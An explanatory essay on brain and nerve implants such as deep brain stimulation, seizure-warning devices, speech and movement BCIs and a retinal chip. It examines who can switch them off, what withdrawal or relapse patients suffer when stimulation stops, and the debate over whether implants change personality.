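# Who Controls the Off Switch When AI Is Part of a Person's Body or Mind

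## What counts as an off switch when the machine is inside a person?

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in 1997, for tremor, and doctors now also use it for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy, dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions) and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Other implants that stimulate or record from the nervous system restore some sight, warn of seizures, or turn brain activity into speech and movement, and some now contain AI. In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The off switch is harder to define when the machine is inside a person than when the AI is a separate device with its own switch.

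### The parts of one system

Medtronic's Percept, a deep-brain stimulation system, is a common example. More than 40,000 people had a Percept stimulator by early 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic's adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease*. Surgeons usually place the neurostimulator, a battery-powered pulse generator, in the chest. An extension wire connects it to leads that carry current to electrodes in the brain. The clinician uses a programming device to set the strength, rate and width of the pulses and to choose which electrodes deliver them. The patient has a handset with an app, and a small communicator that links the handset to the implant. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), the patient can adjust stimulation only within limits that the clinician has set.

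Medtronic's *DBS therapy patient programmer*, a quick guide for users, describes a handset for deep brain stimulation with an OFF button on its home screen. After tapping it, the patient has to confirm the choice and may also have to hold the communicator over the implant before stimulation stops. The clinician decides whether the patient also gets buttons for raising and lowering stimulation, and an arrow turns grey when the patient reaches the limit in that direction. The guide mentions no such condition for the on/off button, so a patient may be able to turn stimulation off but not reduce it slightly.

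Medtronic's handbook for Percept patients warns them to talk to their clinician before switching off the device, because symptoms might return and, for some people, this can cause a serious medical emergency. An earlier brochure for people considering surgery (Medtronic, 2020) presented DBS as reversible because the system can, in most cases, be removed or turned off. The two statements are compatible, because turning off the equipment can still harm the patient.

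Someone other than the patient may also operate the patient's switch. According to the FDA summary, people who cannot operate the patient controls and have no one to help them should not receive the implant. A patient whose spouse works the handset every day meets this requirement.

Medtronic also controls whether some of an implant's features are enabled. Its Percept stimulators contained software for adaptive DBS, in which the implant adjusts its own output, but Medtronic had left it disabled. When the FDA approved the feature on 20 February 2025, it became available in stimulators that patients already had, without surgery or new hardware. The agency had approved the first Percept model in June 2020, so some American patients could have carried the disabled feature for more than four years. Medtronic had been selling the same feature in Japan since May 2020, so what an implant could do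 depended partly on the country its owner lived in.

### Where the AI sits

Conventional DBS contains no AI. The stimulator repeats the settings the clinician chose until somebody changes them.

Adaptive DBS turns the same hardware into a closed-loop device, which reads signals from the body and changes its own output in response. The implant measures the strength of brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles a second around the electrode. In the two-threshold mode, it raises the current when the signal is above the upper threshold, reduces it when the signal is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. In the single-threshold mode, it raises the current when the signal is above the threshold and reduces it when the signal is below. The clinician sets a floor and a ceiling for the current, and the ramps up and down can last from a quarter of a second to half an hour. The floor can be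 zero milliamps, which lets the controller reduce stimulation to nothing without anyone pressing a button. The patient can pause the adaptive mode, but stimulation then continues at a fixed level that the clinician programmed earlier.

Whether adaptive DBS counts as AI is debatable. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano class it as a system that updates and learns after the operation. By the FDA's description, the approved controller applies a threshold rule within limits that a human chose, so it adjusts but does not learn. The neurosurgeons' point about updates still holds, because a company can replace a simple rule with a learned one without moving the electrodes.

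Epilepsy implants differ in whether the device or the user acts on what the implant detects. NeuroPace's RNS System detects abnormal brain activity and responds with stimulation in real time. A seizure-warning device only advises the user. It is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity and turns it into an output such as a warning, text, speech or movement. A trained predictor estimates from the recording whether a seizure is likely, and the device alerts the user, who decides whether to take medicine, sit down or carry on. The user could in principle ignore the device. Yet *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) cites a trial participant, known as Patient R, who did not choose to have her seizure-prediction implant removed and described the loss as losing an irreplaceable part of herself.

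Speech BCIs contain the most AI, in several layers. The best-documented user is Casey Harrell, a man with paralysis from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), whom NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* identifies as the participant in a trial at the University of California, Davis. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the chain:

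1. 256 electrodes in the speech motor cortex record activity as Harrell tries to talk.
2. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network, the decoder, estimates which speech sound Harrell is attempting, out of 39 English phonemes plus silence.
3. Language models assemble the sounds into likely word sequences from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words.
4. When Harrell finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences, and the winner appears on screen. Software can then speak it in a voice modelled on Harrell's own before the illness.

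The decoder also keeps training while Harrell uses it. Sentences that Harrell confirms as correct become new training data, and the system keeps an updated version only if it does better on sentences held back for testing. The decoder's mistakes tend to be grammatical English, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell marked as only mostly correct. Harrell can see such errors, correct them and rate each result. A privacy mode stops the system from saving any data.

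Movement BCIs also use a decoder, but it has a narrower job. NEO, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, is a coin-sized implant that sits between the skull and the membrane covering the brain. According to Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, eight electrode contacts pick up signals from the motor cortex, and a wireless link sends them through the skin to drive an air-powered glove that closes the user's hand. Paradromics makes a competing implant, so its ranking of the technology deserves some caution, but its list of parts is straightforward.

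Retinal implants send information into the nervous system. PRIMA, from the American company Science Corp., is a chip two millimetres square that sits under the retina of people who have lost central vision to advanced macular degeneration. Glasses with a camera project the scene onto the chip as near-infrared light, which the chip turns into electrical stimulation. In Science Corp.'s account, the system relays images and can zoom, and no step involves a model that learns from the wearer. The light also powers the chip, as Scientific American noted, so the implant has no battery and taking off the glasses switches it off.

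### Six ways for a device to stop

Shutdown, then, covers any event that ends a device's function, whether or not anyone presses a button.

| Form of shutdown | Who can trigger it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| User switches it off | The patient, or a helper who works the controls, unplugs the cables or takes off the glasses | Usually at once for the device; the person may have worsened in the meantime |
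| Clinician switches it off | Anyone with the clinician programmer and access to the patient | Yes, by restoring the earlier settings |
| Battery runs out | Nobody has to decide; a missed recharge or a late replacement is enough | By recharging, or by surgery if the battery is not rechargeable |
| Software change | The manufacturer or research team, often with a regulator's permission | Only if whoever controls the software restores the old version |
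| Loss of support | The manufacturer, a new owner of the company, or the sponsor of a trial | Only if someone else takes over parts, repairs and software |
| Explantation (surgical removal) | A surgeon, normally with the patient's consent; infection or the end of a trial can force the issue | Only by another operation, which may not restore what the person had |

The patient's own button is the only item in the table that looks like an everyday off switch. Further down the table, the power to stop and restart the device moves away from the user. The battery is an odd case because it stops the therapy by default. Percept's app shows an alert as the battery nears the end of its service, and if no one acts on it, the therapy ends.

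The effects of an implant can also outlast its removal. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) describes a man called Dong, paralysed in a car accident, who received the NEO implant in November 2024 and trained with it for at least six hours a day. After doctors removed it, he could still write his name, using his left hand to support his right. This account covers only one patient and comes from the university whose hospital ran the trial, so it is not evidence of how often the benefit lasts.

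The table also doesn't cover the failure that worries Tavallaii and colleagues most, in which a decoder's accuracy or a stimulation setting drifts while the device appears to run normally. This can happen without anyone switching anything off. The patient would report an implant that stopped working, but both the patient and the surgeon could miss a gradual decline for months.

Software changes raise a related problem about informed consent, which is a person's voluntary agreement to a procedure after an adequate explanation that they are able to understand. Tavallaii and colleagues imagine a DBS patient whose algorithm has been updated twice in the eighteen months since surgery. The version named in the consent form is no longer running. They argue that consent forms should treat the device and its algorithm separately, because the patient agrees to both but only the algorithm changes after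 the operation.

### What people were using in 2026

BCIs were available only in trials until 13 March 2026, when China's drug regulator cleared NEO for sale. Reuters' *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* (2026) reported this as the first approval of a BCI for commercial use anywhere. The approval is limited to adults aged 18 to 60 with spinal cord injuries in the neck who retain some use of the upper arm but cannot fully grasp. It is based on 36 implant procedures with 18 months of follow-up. Paradromics put the total cost at roughly $41,000 to $69,000, which public insurance did not yet cover.

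Which device was "first" also depends on what counts as a BCI. Medtronic described its American launch of adaptive DBS, a year earlier, as the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever. Paradromics would exclude such stimulators because they record brain activity to treat it, whereas a BCI in the strict sense decodes what the user is trying to do. For the question of control, the number of people with each device matters more than whether it is called a BCI. Tens of thousands already have stimulators that can read brain signals, while a few dozen have a decoder like NEO.

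PRIMA followed in July, with European certification that allows its sale in 30 countries. Science Corp. reported that patients in a 38-person trial gained an average of 25.5 letters on a standard eye chart, and that 80% had improved by at least ten letters after a year. The company expected the first commercial implant to take place soon in Germany. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Max Hodak, compared the view to looking through a straw. The implant is expected to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

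In the United States these devices remained experimental. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced in November that the FDA had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. By then, more than 30 people had taken part in its studies, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Harrell's record best shows what daily reliance on such a device looks like. Card and colleagues report that Harrell used the BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and held a full-time job. The alternatives were a head-controlled mouse, at about six words a minute, or an expert interpreter, at about seven. Harrell rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, though only 53% were exactly right without correction.

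For the first nine months of the nearly two years, a research assistant had to set up and oversee every session. On day 281 after the surgery, a change to the trial's FDA permission let Harrell's care partners connect the equipment themselves, and average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. That change did more for Harrell's access to speech than most decoder improvements could have. Even then, Harrell needed trained care partners to connect the cables to the skull sockets and power up the computers each day.

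This evidence comes from one participant, Harrell, whose bulky system could not leave the house. But the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes another person with ALS who used a different implanted BCI at home for around seven years. Tu (2026) surveyed the safety evidence and found that patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete. The reported harms included wound complications, stimulation effects and the loss of functions participants may depend on. Tu proposes that safety monitoring extend to the end of a device's use.

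### Able, entitled, obliged

"Who controls the off switch?" can mean who is able to stop the device or who is entitled to stop it. Ability depends on the hardware, the software and who holds the controls, and the table covers most of this. Entitlement is a matter of law and ethics. A spouse who operates a Percept handset can turn off the stimulation, and a company may be able to do much the same from another continent by withdrawing its software, but that ability does not give either of them the right to do it.

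An implant that everyone leaves alone will eventually stop, unlike the machine in the usual picture of an off switch, which stays on until someone turns it off. Someone has to recharge or replace the implant's battery, maintain its software and stock its parts. Tavallaii and colleagues want surgeons to ask, before the patient signs, whose name will be on the maintenance contract in 2035. Harrell already needs a care partner and about twenty minutes of setup every day.

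## What happens to people when the device stops?

Cutting the power to a brain implant can put its user in intensive care, even though this is the usual way to make a faulty machine safe. In at least one case, nobody noticed the device had stopped until a routine check. Most cases fall between these extremes. The illness may return to about its old level (a relapse), or symptoms may rise above that level (a rebound). The user may also lose an ability that only the device provided, even though the illness is no worse.

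### Withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson's disease

The most dangerous result of stopping deep brain stimulation (DBS) is withdrawal syndrome, a severe and sometimes life-threatening worsening of symptoms. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024) describes its course, drawing on the German Society of Neurology's guideline on Parkinson's disease. The typical patient has done well with a stimulator for years. Within hours or days of the stimulator failing, the patient becomes stiff and barely able to move, develops a fever and grows drowsy or confused. Blood pressure, sweating and other automatic functions become unstable. Blood tests show high levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle.

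The usual drugs do little once stimulation stops. The main one is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. In one group of patients cited in the guideline, movement declined to the worst stage on the usual scale even though doctors raised the medication above three grams a day. Patients recover when stimulation resumes, so the guideline recommends that doctors restart it as early as possible and use drugs only until then.

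The gap often has mundane causes. A rechargeable stimulator needs 15 to 25 minutes of charging a day, or about 90 minutes a week, and an older patient with memory problems may forget to charge it. Other patients live far from a DBS centre or don't know who will pay for a new battery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals postponed check-ups and operations while batteries ran down. Rajan, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) treated two patients through long crises and also warn, in *Malignant Subthalamic Nucleus‐Deep Brain Stimulation Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease*, that medical and economic reasons can rule out early surgery.

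Infection is harder to deal with, because the surgeon has to remove the hardware that is keeping the patient well. Surgeons normally wait six weeks to three months before implanting a replacement, so that the infection does not spread to it. A patient in withdrawal may not survive that long. *Life-threatening DBS withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson's disease* (Reuter, Deuschl and colleagues, 2018) describes five patients who had used DBS for an average of 11 years. After removal, their average score on a standard movement scale, where higher is worse, rose from 38 to 78 despite the best possible levodopa dose. Surgeons implanted new hardware after 23 days on average, and in one case after three days. The average score fell to 40, all five patients survived, and none had a new infection. The German guideline now accepts early reimplantation in such cases.

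Doctors can also miss that a device has stopped. Azar, Jaber and colleagues (2022), in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome*, describe a 76-year-old woman who arrived at hospital after four days of fever and confusion. The team suspected pneumonia and spent most of a week giving antibiotics and looking for an infection. On day six they raised her levodopa, without success. They looked into her stimulator's battery only after that, and nobody had replaced it since her operation about nine years earlier. She received a new stimulator on day nine, improved within hours and had no fever the next day. Azar and colleagues also list earlier published cases, in which one man died after a late replacement and two patients died without one. In at least two of the listed cases the stimulator had been switched off, so the syndrome can occur without a flat battery or an infection.

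Nobody has established why the drugs fail. Azar and colleagues suggest that the brain adapts to years of high-frequency stimulation and then cannot manage without it. But Parkinson's disease also keeps advancing while the stimulator suppresses the symptoms, so someone who loses stimulation after 11 years has a disease that has progressed for 11 years since surgery. That makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse is a rebound and how much is the underlying disease.

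### One in 70 or one in nine

Case reports show that withdrawal syndrome happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. *Deep Brain Stimulation–Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* (Grimaldi, Eusebio and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 people who had the syndrome with 15 who lost stimulation but did not develop it. Those with the syndrome had generally lived with Parkinson's for longer and had their stimulators for longer. The risk can't be calculated from these group sizes, because the researchers took their cases from the literature and their own clinic, and doctors have little reason to publish an uneventful battery failure.

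In *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 210 patients with a stimulator, whether or not the device had ever shut down. It had shut down in 28 of them, and three of those 28 developed withdrawal syndrome and needed intensive care.

Three out of 210 is 1.4%, and three out of 28 is 10.7%. The 1.4% is the relevant figure for somebody deciding whether to have the operation, because it allows for the good chance that the device will not stop unexpectedly. It covers only the years of follow-up, though, and more batteries will run down as time passes. The 10.7% is more relevant to somebody whose battery is nearly empty, and to anyone who proposes to turn off a working stimulator. The fit in that second case is imperfect, because the researchers left out patients whose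 doctors had switched off the device on purpose for programming or experiments.

With only three events, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 10.7% runs from roughly 2% to 28%. The study's tables also list all three patients under battery shutdown, although one, a 31-year-old man, lost stimulation because of an infection. The same three people seem to appear, with matching ages and histories, in a congress abstract by Omercikoglu Ozden, Irmak and Gunal (2025), *DBS Withdrawal Syndrome in Advanced Parkinson’s Disease*, so anyone adding up published cases could easily count them twice.

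The other 25 patients stayed stable or had only a temporary worsening of movement. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues conclude that a flat battery usually does not lead to withdrawal syndrome and that earlier case reports may have overrepresented the worst outcomes. This is the best evidence that most people with Parkinson's can survive stopping DBS. It is weakened because the study does not report how long those 25 went without stimulation, and patients who got a new battery within days might not have managed for months.

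Pötter-Nerger and colleagues describe a cohort with longer gaps in stimulation. At one hospital, 15 of 434 DBS patients had parts of the system removed because of infection and went two to three months without stimulation. Twelve waited at home with severe swings in their movement. The other three (20% of those who lost stimulation, or 0.7% of all the hospital's DBS patients) needed intensive care, and two of these three died.

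The guideline's risk factors for harm when stimulation stops include more than five years of DBS, more than 15 years of Parkinson's, older age, and an excellent response to stimulation that let the patient cut down on drugs. If these are right, stopping becomes more dangerous the longer and better the implant has worked, which is one reason to give an adaptive stimulator a safer fallback than zero stimulation. But the three severe cases from 2026 fit the list badly. The patients were 73, 54 and 31, none had had Parkinson's for 15 years, and only one had used DBS for more than five. The guideline rates its evidence as weak, although every expert on the panel voted for the recommendations.

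### Depression comes back, and may be slow to leave

Investigators in depression trials have switched off stimulators without telling the patients. Holtzheimer, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Unipolar and Bipolar Depression*, implanted electrodes in 17 people whose depression had persisted through at least four treatments. The electrodes stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain that is involved in mood. After 24 weeks, the investigators told patients that chance would decide whether stimulation continued, but they planned to switch off every patient's stimulator.

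The first three patients all relapsed fully within two weeks. The investigators expected them to improve quickly when stimulation was turned back on, but all three recovered more gradually than when they first received it. In the meantime they were very distressed and had more suicidal thoughts. The investigators abandoned this phase of the trial, and the remaining patients kept their stimulation.

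Two of the three patients had guessed that the stimulator was still on and that their depression had come back by itself. Stimulation at this target produces no bodily sensation, so patients can judge only by their mood whether the device is on. A patient whose battery has died might therefore blame the illness or themselves. The wrong guesses also make it less likely that fear of being switched off caused the relapses.

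Holtzheimer and colleagues argue that the symptoms patients had after stimulation stopped were a return of the illness rather than a withdrawal effect. The symptoms came back over days, were limited to those of depression, and eased once stimulation resumed. No patient who reached remission in the trial relapsed while stimulation continued.

*A randomized double-blind crossover trial of deep brain stimulation* (Puigdemont, Portella and colleagues, 2015) tested the same target in Barcelona with a stricter design. The trial enrolled five patients who had been in remission with DBS for at least three months. Each had three months of real stimulation and three months of sham stimulation, in random order, and neither the patient nor the psychiatrist who rated the symptoms knew which one the patient was receiving. If a patient's score reached the relapse range at two visits, the researchers would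 switch the stimulation back on or adjust it.

At the end of real stimulation, four of the five patients were in remission and none had relapsed. At the end of sham stimulation, two were still in remission, two had relapsed and one was getting steadily worse. Across the two trials, five of eight people relapsed after a concealed switch-off, one deteriorated and two stayed well. The Barcelona patients may have done better because their trial admitted only people who had already fully recovered.

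Patients' expectations complicate the result. The three who had real stimulation first became somewhat worse, mostly more anxious, while the current was still running. Puigdemont and colleagues suspect that the prospect of losing it upset them, and point to earlier experiments in which people with Parkinson's moved worse when researchers only pretended to turn their stimulators off. The trial may also have missed some relapses, because three months may be too short for the benefit of earlier stimulation to wear off. The researchers considered a longer sham period unacceptable on ethical and safety grounds, so similar trials are unlikely to give a much better answer.

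### When patients end up worse than before

The clearest evidence of rebound comes from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Brown University (2011) reported that patients' depression, anxiety and obsessions came back when a battery ran down, a wire broke or a metal detector shut the stimulator off.

Ooms, Blankers and colleagues (2014), in *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation*, switched off the stimulators of 16 patients for a week. The patients had undergone surgery for their obsessions and had been treated for at least a year. Their scores for obsessions and compulsions rose by 50%, which the researchers class as a relapse. Their anxiety and depression scores rose by more than 80% on average, to about 40% above their level before surgery.

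Fear of the device being switched off could explain part of that. However, *Cognitive-behavioural therapy augments the effects of deep brain stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports the same pattern in a double-blind phase of its trial. Obsessive-compulsive symptoms returned to baseline, while anxiety and depression became worse than at baseline.

It is less clear how long a rebound lasts, since a week is a short time. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients. Some whose compulsions had never improved still felt worse with the device off than they had before getting it, and the effect did not seem to fade. If that is right, an implant may be hard to turn off even when it has failed as a treatment.

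After stimulation resumed, symptoms eased much faster than in the depression trial. In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters* (de Koning, Figee and colleagues, 2016), 15 patients went a week without stimulation, and their average anxiety and depression went from mild to severe. Thirty minutes after the researchers switched the stimulators back on, the patients rated their obsessions 51% lower and their depression 48% lower. They knew the stimulators were on, so relief may explain some of the improvement. Some of the patients may also have been in the study by Ooms and colleagues, which came from the same Amsterdam hospital. One participant was already turning the stimulator off every evening and on again every morning because the restart lifted their mood for the day.

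### A patient who stayed well

*Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* (Maatoug, Valero-Cabré and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient in Paris, a boilermaker who developed obsessive–compulsive disorder after his jacket caught fire at work. For years he scored between 21 and 28 on a 40-point severity scale, despite several drugs, psychotherapy and magnetic stimulation. Three months after deep brain stimulation (DBS) began, his score had fallen from 22 to 3. At a routine check, his psychiatrist discovered that the device's battery had been flat for some time, but nobody could work out when it had died.

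The doctors and the patient agreed to leave it that way, because another operation carried risks and he had no complaints. Twelve months later he scored 7 and still had no symptoms.

The case shows that a stopped stimulator doesn't always need replacing, but it is unclear why this patient managed without his. Maatoug and colleagues consider a placebo effect, tiny lesions from the surgery, a spontaneous recovery, and a short burst of real stimulation that worked together with his medication. He was also unusual in that his illness began in middle age after an accident, and he gave up heavy drinking at around the time he improved. It would be risky to expect the same of other patients, and Maatoug and colleagues cite a group of American patients with the same disorder whose symptoms got worse when their devices failed. Still, it took an accidental battery failure for his doctors to learn that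 he could manage without stimulation.

### Losing an ability

A speech BCI does not suppress a disease, so stopping it causes neither a relapse nor a rebound. If the decoder stopped, Casey Harrell's ALS would be no worse, but he would have to go back to the head-controlled mouse or the interpreter and try to keep working much more slowly.

Evidence on this kind of loss is more limited than for DBS because it comes mostly from how people use their devices rather than from trials of stopping them. Some of the benefit may remain, as Dong's handwriting did after the NEO implant was removed. Other people have reported altered emotions or a sense of powerlessness after removal, according to the review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*.

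A person can also lose their alternatives to a device while it is still working. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a woman with ALS who at first needed her BCI only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. Her eye movements then deteriorated, and by autumn 2019 she had stopped using the eye tracker. A night mode added in September 2020 let her call a caregiver to give her medication or clear her airway. Over the next 11 months she used the BCI for 20 to 24 hours a day. By then her only voluntary movement was at the corner of her mouth, which she could use to answer yes-or-no questions, but only when someone was already in the room.

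## Do brain implants change who a person is?

If Casey Harrell's speech decoder stopped, nobody would think he had become someone else. Other people with implants say the device altered their tastes, their confidence or their idea of who they are, and for some of them switching it off would undo that. There is good evidence that such changes happen to some people, but how often they happen is poorly known, partly because writers use "personality change" to mean several different things.

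### Four kinds of change

Changes in mood or impulse are the easiest to see. A patient may become elated, irritable or reckless after surgery or after a clinician raises the implant's current, but often settles within weeks or months. *Neuropsychological and psychiatric changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Witt, Daniels and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier reports of hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, in 4% to 15% of patients after surgery.

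A change in behaviour counts as a change in personality traits only if it lasts. Psychologists measure traits with questionnaires about how a person usually behaves, such as how sociable or careful they are. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* follows the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 in treating personality as a persistent pattern of inner experience and behaviour. By that standard, a man who spends recklessly for two weeks has had an episode, but his personality hasn't changed.

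People describe a felt change of self when they say they are no longer themselves, or that they have finally become themselves. Philosophers often discuss this in terms of narrative identity, the story a person tells about who they are and how they came to be that way. A felt change may not match the results of personality questionnaires, because a person's traits can shift without their noticing. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* warns that the terms are used inconsistently. One ethicist treats personality as part of narrative identity, while two others define it so broadly that it includes movement and sensation.

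A person keeps their numerical identity if they are literally the same individual after the operation as before it. None of the cases below comes close to casting doubt on that. The patients remember having the surgery, and they are still married to the same people. If an operation did change numerical identity, someone other than the current patient would have signed the consent form. A daughter who says her father has been "a different person" since his operation doesn't mean that he is no longer her father.

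### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 59-year-old patient in Amsterdam, called Mr B, who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward. His anxiety and obsessions eased within six weeks. His doctors then added cognitive behavioural therapy, and within six months his score on the usual 40-point severity scale had fallen from 33 to 8. He felt calm, confident and assertive, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

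One man who had stimulators implanted in his brain had never cared much about music before the operation. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones, and his tastes had stayed the same for decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years. While he listened, he would pace the room, feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash, apparently without realising it, and played his old favourites again.

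Mantione and colleagues take the immediate return of Mr B.'s old taste as a sign that stimulation directly caused the new one. They think he had not simply swapped one compulsion for another, because listening gave him pleasure, no anxiety came before it, and he felt no discomfort if somebody prevented it. They also suggest that the treatment made him confident, and that the songs suited the man he now felt himself to be. Mr B. remarked that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS".

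The confidence explanation is hard to rule out. When the device switched off by accident, Mr. B. may also have lost the relief that stimulation had brought. Ooms and colleagues found that anxiety and depression can rise sharply when stimulation for this disorder stops. Mr. B. may have stopped wanting to hear Johnny Cash because he stopped feeling like Mr. B. II. Nobody planned the interruptions, and the report mentions no test of his taste while the device was off. This is also a single case, but his taste seems to have switched back and forth with the device more than once, which coincidence explains poorly.

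The case doesn't fit neatly into one kind of change. The new taste lasted for years, as a trait does, but only while the current was on. A standard personality questionnaire might have missed it, although Mr B. thought the overall change in himself was large enough to deserve a new name.

### Six people with a seizure warning

The seizure-warning implant never stimulates the brain, so any change it causes in a person must come from what they learn from the warnings and do about them, or from the experience of living with the device.

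For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who received this implant in its first human trial, at three Australian hospitals. The system used AI techniques to learn each patient's brain patterns. The researchers asked open-ended questions, interviewing five patients in person for about an hour on average and the sixth by email. They transcribed the answers, coded them by hand and sorted them into three themes: life with epilepsy, the sense of control and the sense of self.

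Four of the six patients felt more in control. Patient 1 could "push on" with things he wanted to do, such as playing cricket, and didn't think the device had changed him as a person. Patients 2 and 5 also spoke of greater confidence. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

Patient 6 described a much stronger attachment to her device than the others did. She said it was like an alien at first and later like a teddy bear that stayed beside her at night. With it, she could bake and take a bath safely, she slept better, and she trusted her own decisions. She said "it was me, it became me", and that with the device she had found herself. Whether a device can literally be part of someone relates to the extended mind thesis, the view that things outside the brain can be parts of a mind. An attachment like this becomes a practical problem when a trial ends, as it later did for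 one participant, Rita Leggett.

Patient 3 had the opposite experience. Her seizures began when she was sixteen, and she had coped by pretending her epilepsy didn't exist. Her handheld warning unit was "always beeping and always red", which made pretending impossible. Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time. She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again.

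Gilbert and colleagues describe both women as examples of self-estrangement, "deteriorative" in Patient 3 and "restorative" in Patient 6. The term suits Patient 3 but is an odd description of Patient 6, who said the device had helped her find herself. The researchers point to her feeling that nothing could stop her, which they treat as a distorted view of her abilities. But someone who can take a bath without worrying about a seizure can do more than before.

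They also suggest that trials might turn away people who already struggle to reconcile their illness with their self-image. Patient 3's case alone is weak support for this, though they point out that the people turned away wouldn't lose an established treatment, since the trial was an experiment. They accept that six people can't represent patients in general and that the cause of the changes is unclear. The study also has no interviews from before the surgery, so the participants' comparisons with their earlier selves rely on memory.

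### A large debate about few patients

Frederic Gilbert, who led those interviews, soon argued that ethicists had made far too much of such evidence about DBS. *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that DBS changes personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity or the self. Of the 64 first-hand studies of patients it found, 43 did not support a direct link, and only eight (12.5%), none with a control group, gave significant evidence of one. The reports of change came from studies covering 168 patients, not all of whom had changed, at a time when about 150,000 people had received DBS. Meanwhile, the number of theoretical papers about the danger kept growing.

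The three reviewers were worried about people deciding whether to have surgery. In a later response to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen argue that if fear of an unproven side effect leads someone to refuse a useful operation, the ethicists who spread the fear bear much of the responsibility.

They were right that the evidence was thin, but their count of 168 in about 150,000 patients is a poor guide to how common the changes are, because nobody had asked the rest. In Gilbert's earlier interview study, eight of 17 people with DBS reported some change in how they saw themselves. That sample is also too small to give a reliable rate, but the gap between the two results shows how much the reported rate depends on whether anyone asks patients.

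The journal *Neuroethics* published nine replies, which Gilbert and colleagues summarise. Bluhm and Cabrera objected that the search terms had excluded relevant work. A neurologist whose patient becomes manic will probably write "hypomania" in the report rather than "authenticity". They also pointed out that randomised trials are bad at detecting rare side effects.

Mosley and colleagues replied with ten new cases of people with Parkinson's who developed behavioural or psychiatric symptoms after DBS. Three of the ten had no psychiatric history. The symptoms eased when doctors adjusted the stimulation or repositioned an electrode, and this improvement is some of the best evidence that the current itself can change behaviour. None of the patients believed they had acquired a new identity, but some felt that the stimulation had overridden their will, and others felt that it had brought back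 a younger, more energetic self.

Another reply drew on interviews with 16 clinicians. Those who treated movement disorders often saw personality changes in the first three months, but most of these changes passed. Those who treated psychiatric conditions described none. This may partly be because they were trying to alter their patients' moods and didn't count the results as personality changes.

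Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that such changes are relatively rare but doubted that the controlled trials Gilbert wanted could show what causes them. Researchers could compare the same patient with the stimulator on and off. If the current changes the patient's personality without relieving the illness, stimulation is probably the direct cause. If it relieves the illness and the personality stays the same, then getting better does not by itself change people. But often, as seems to be the case with Mr B., the illness and the personality change together, and the personality changes back when the current stops. The current may then have changed the personality directly, or indirectly by making the patient feel better.

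To tell whether a change in personality comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS) itself or from the illness improving, researchers would need a comparison group who were just as ill at the start and improved just as much without DBS. Few such people exist, because doctors often use DBS only after other treatments have failed.

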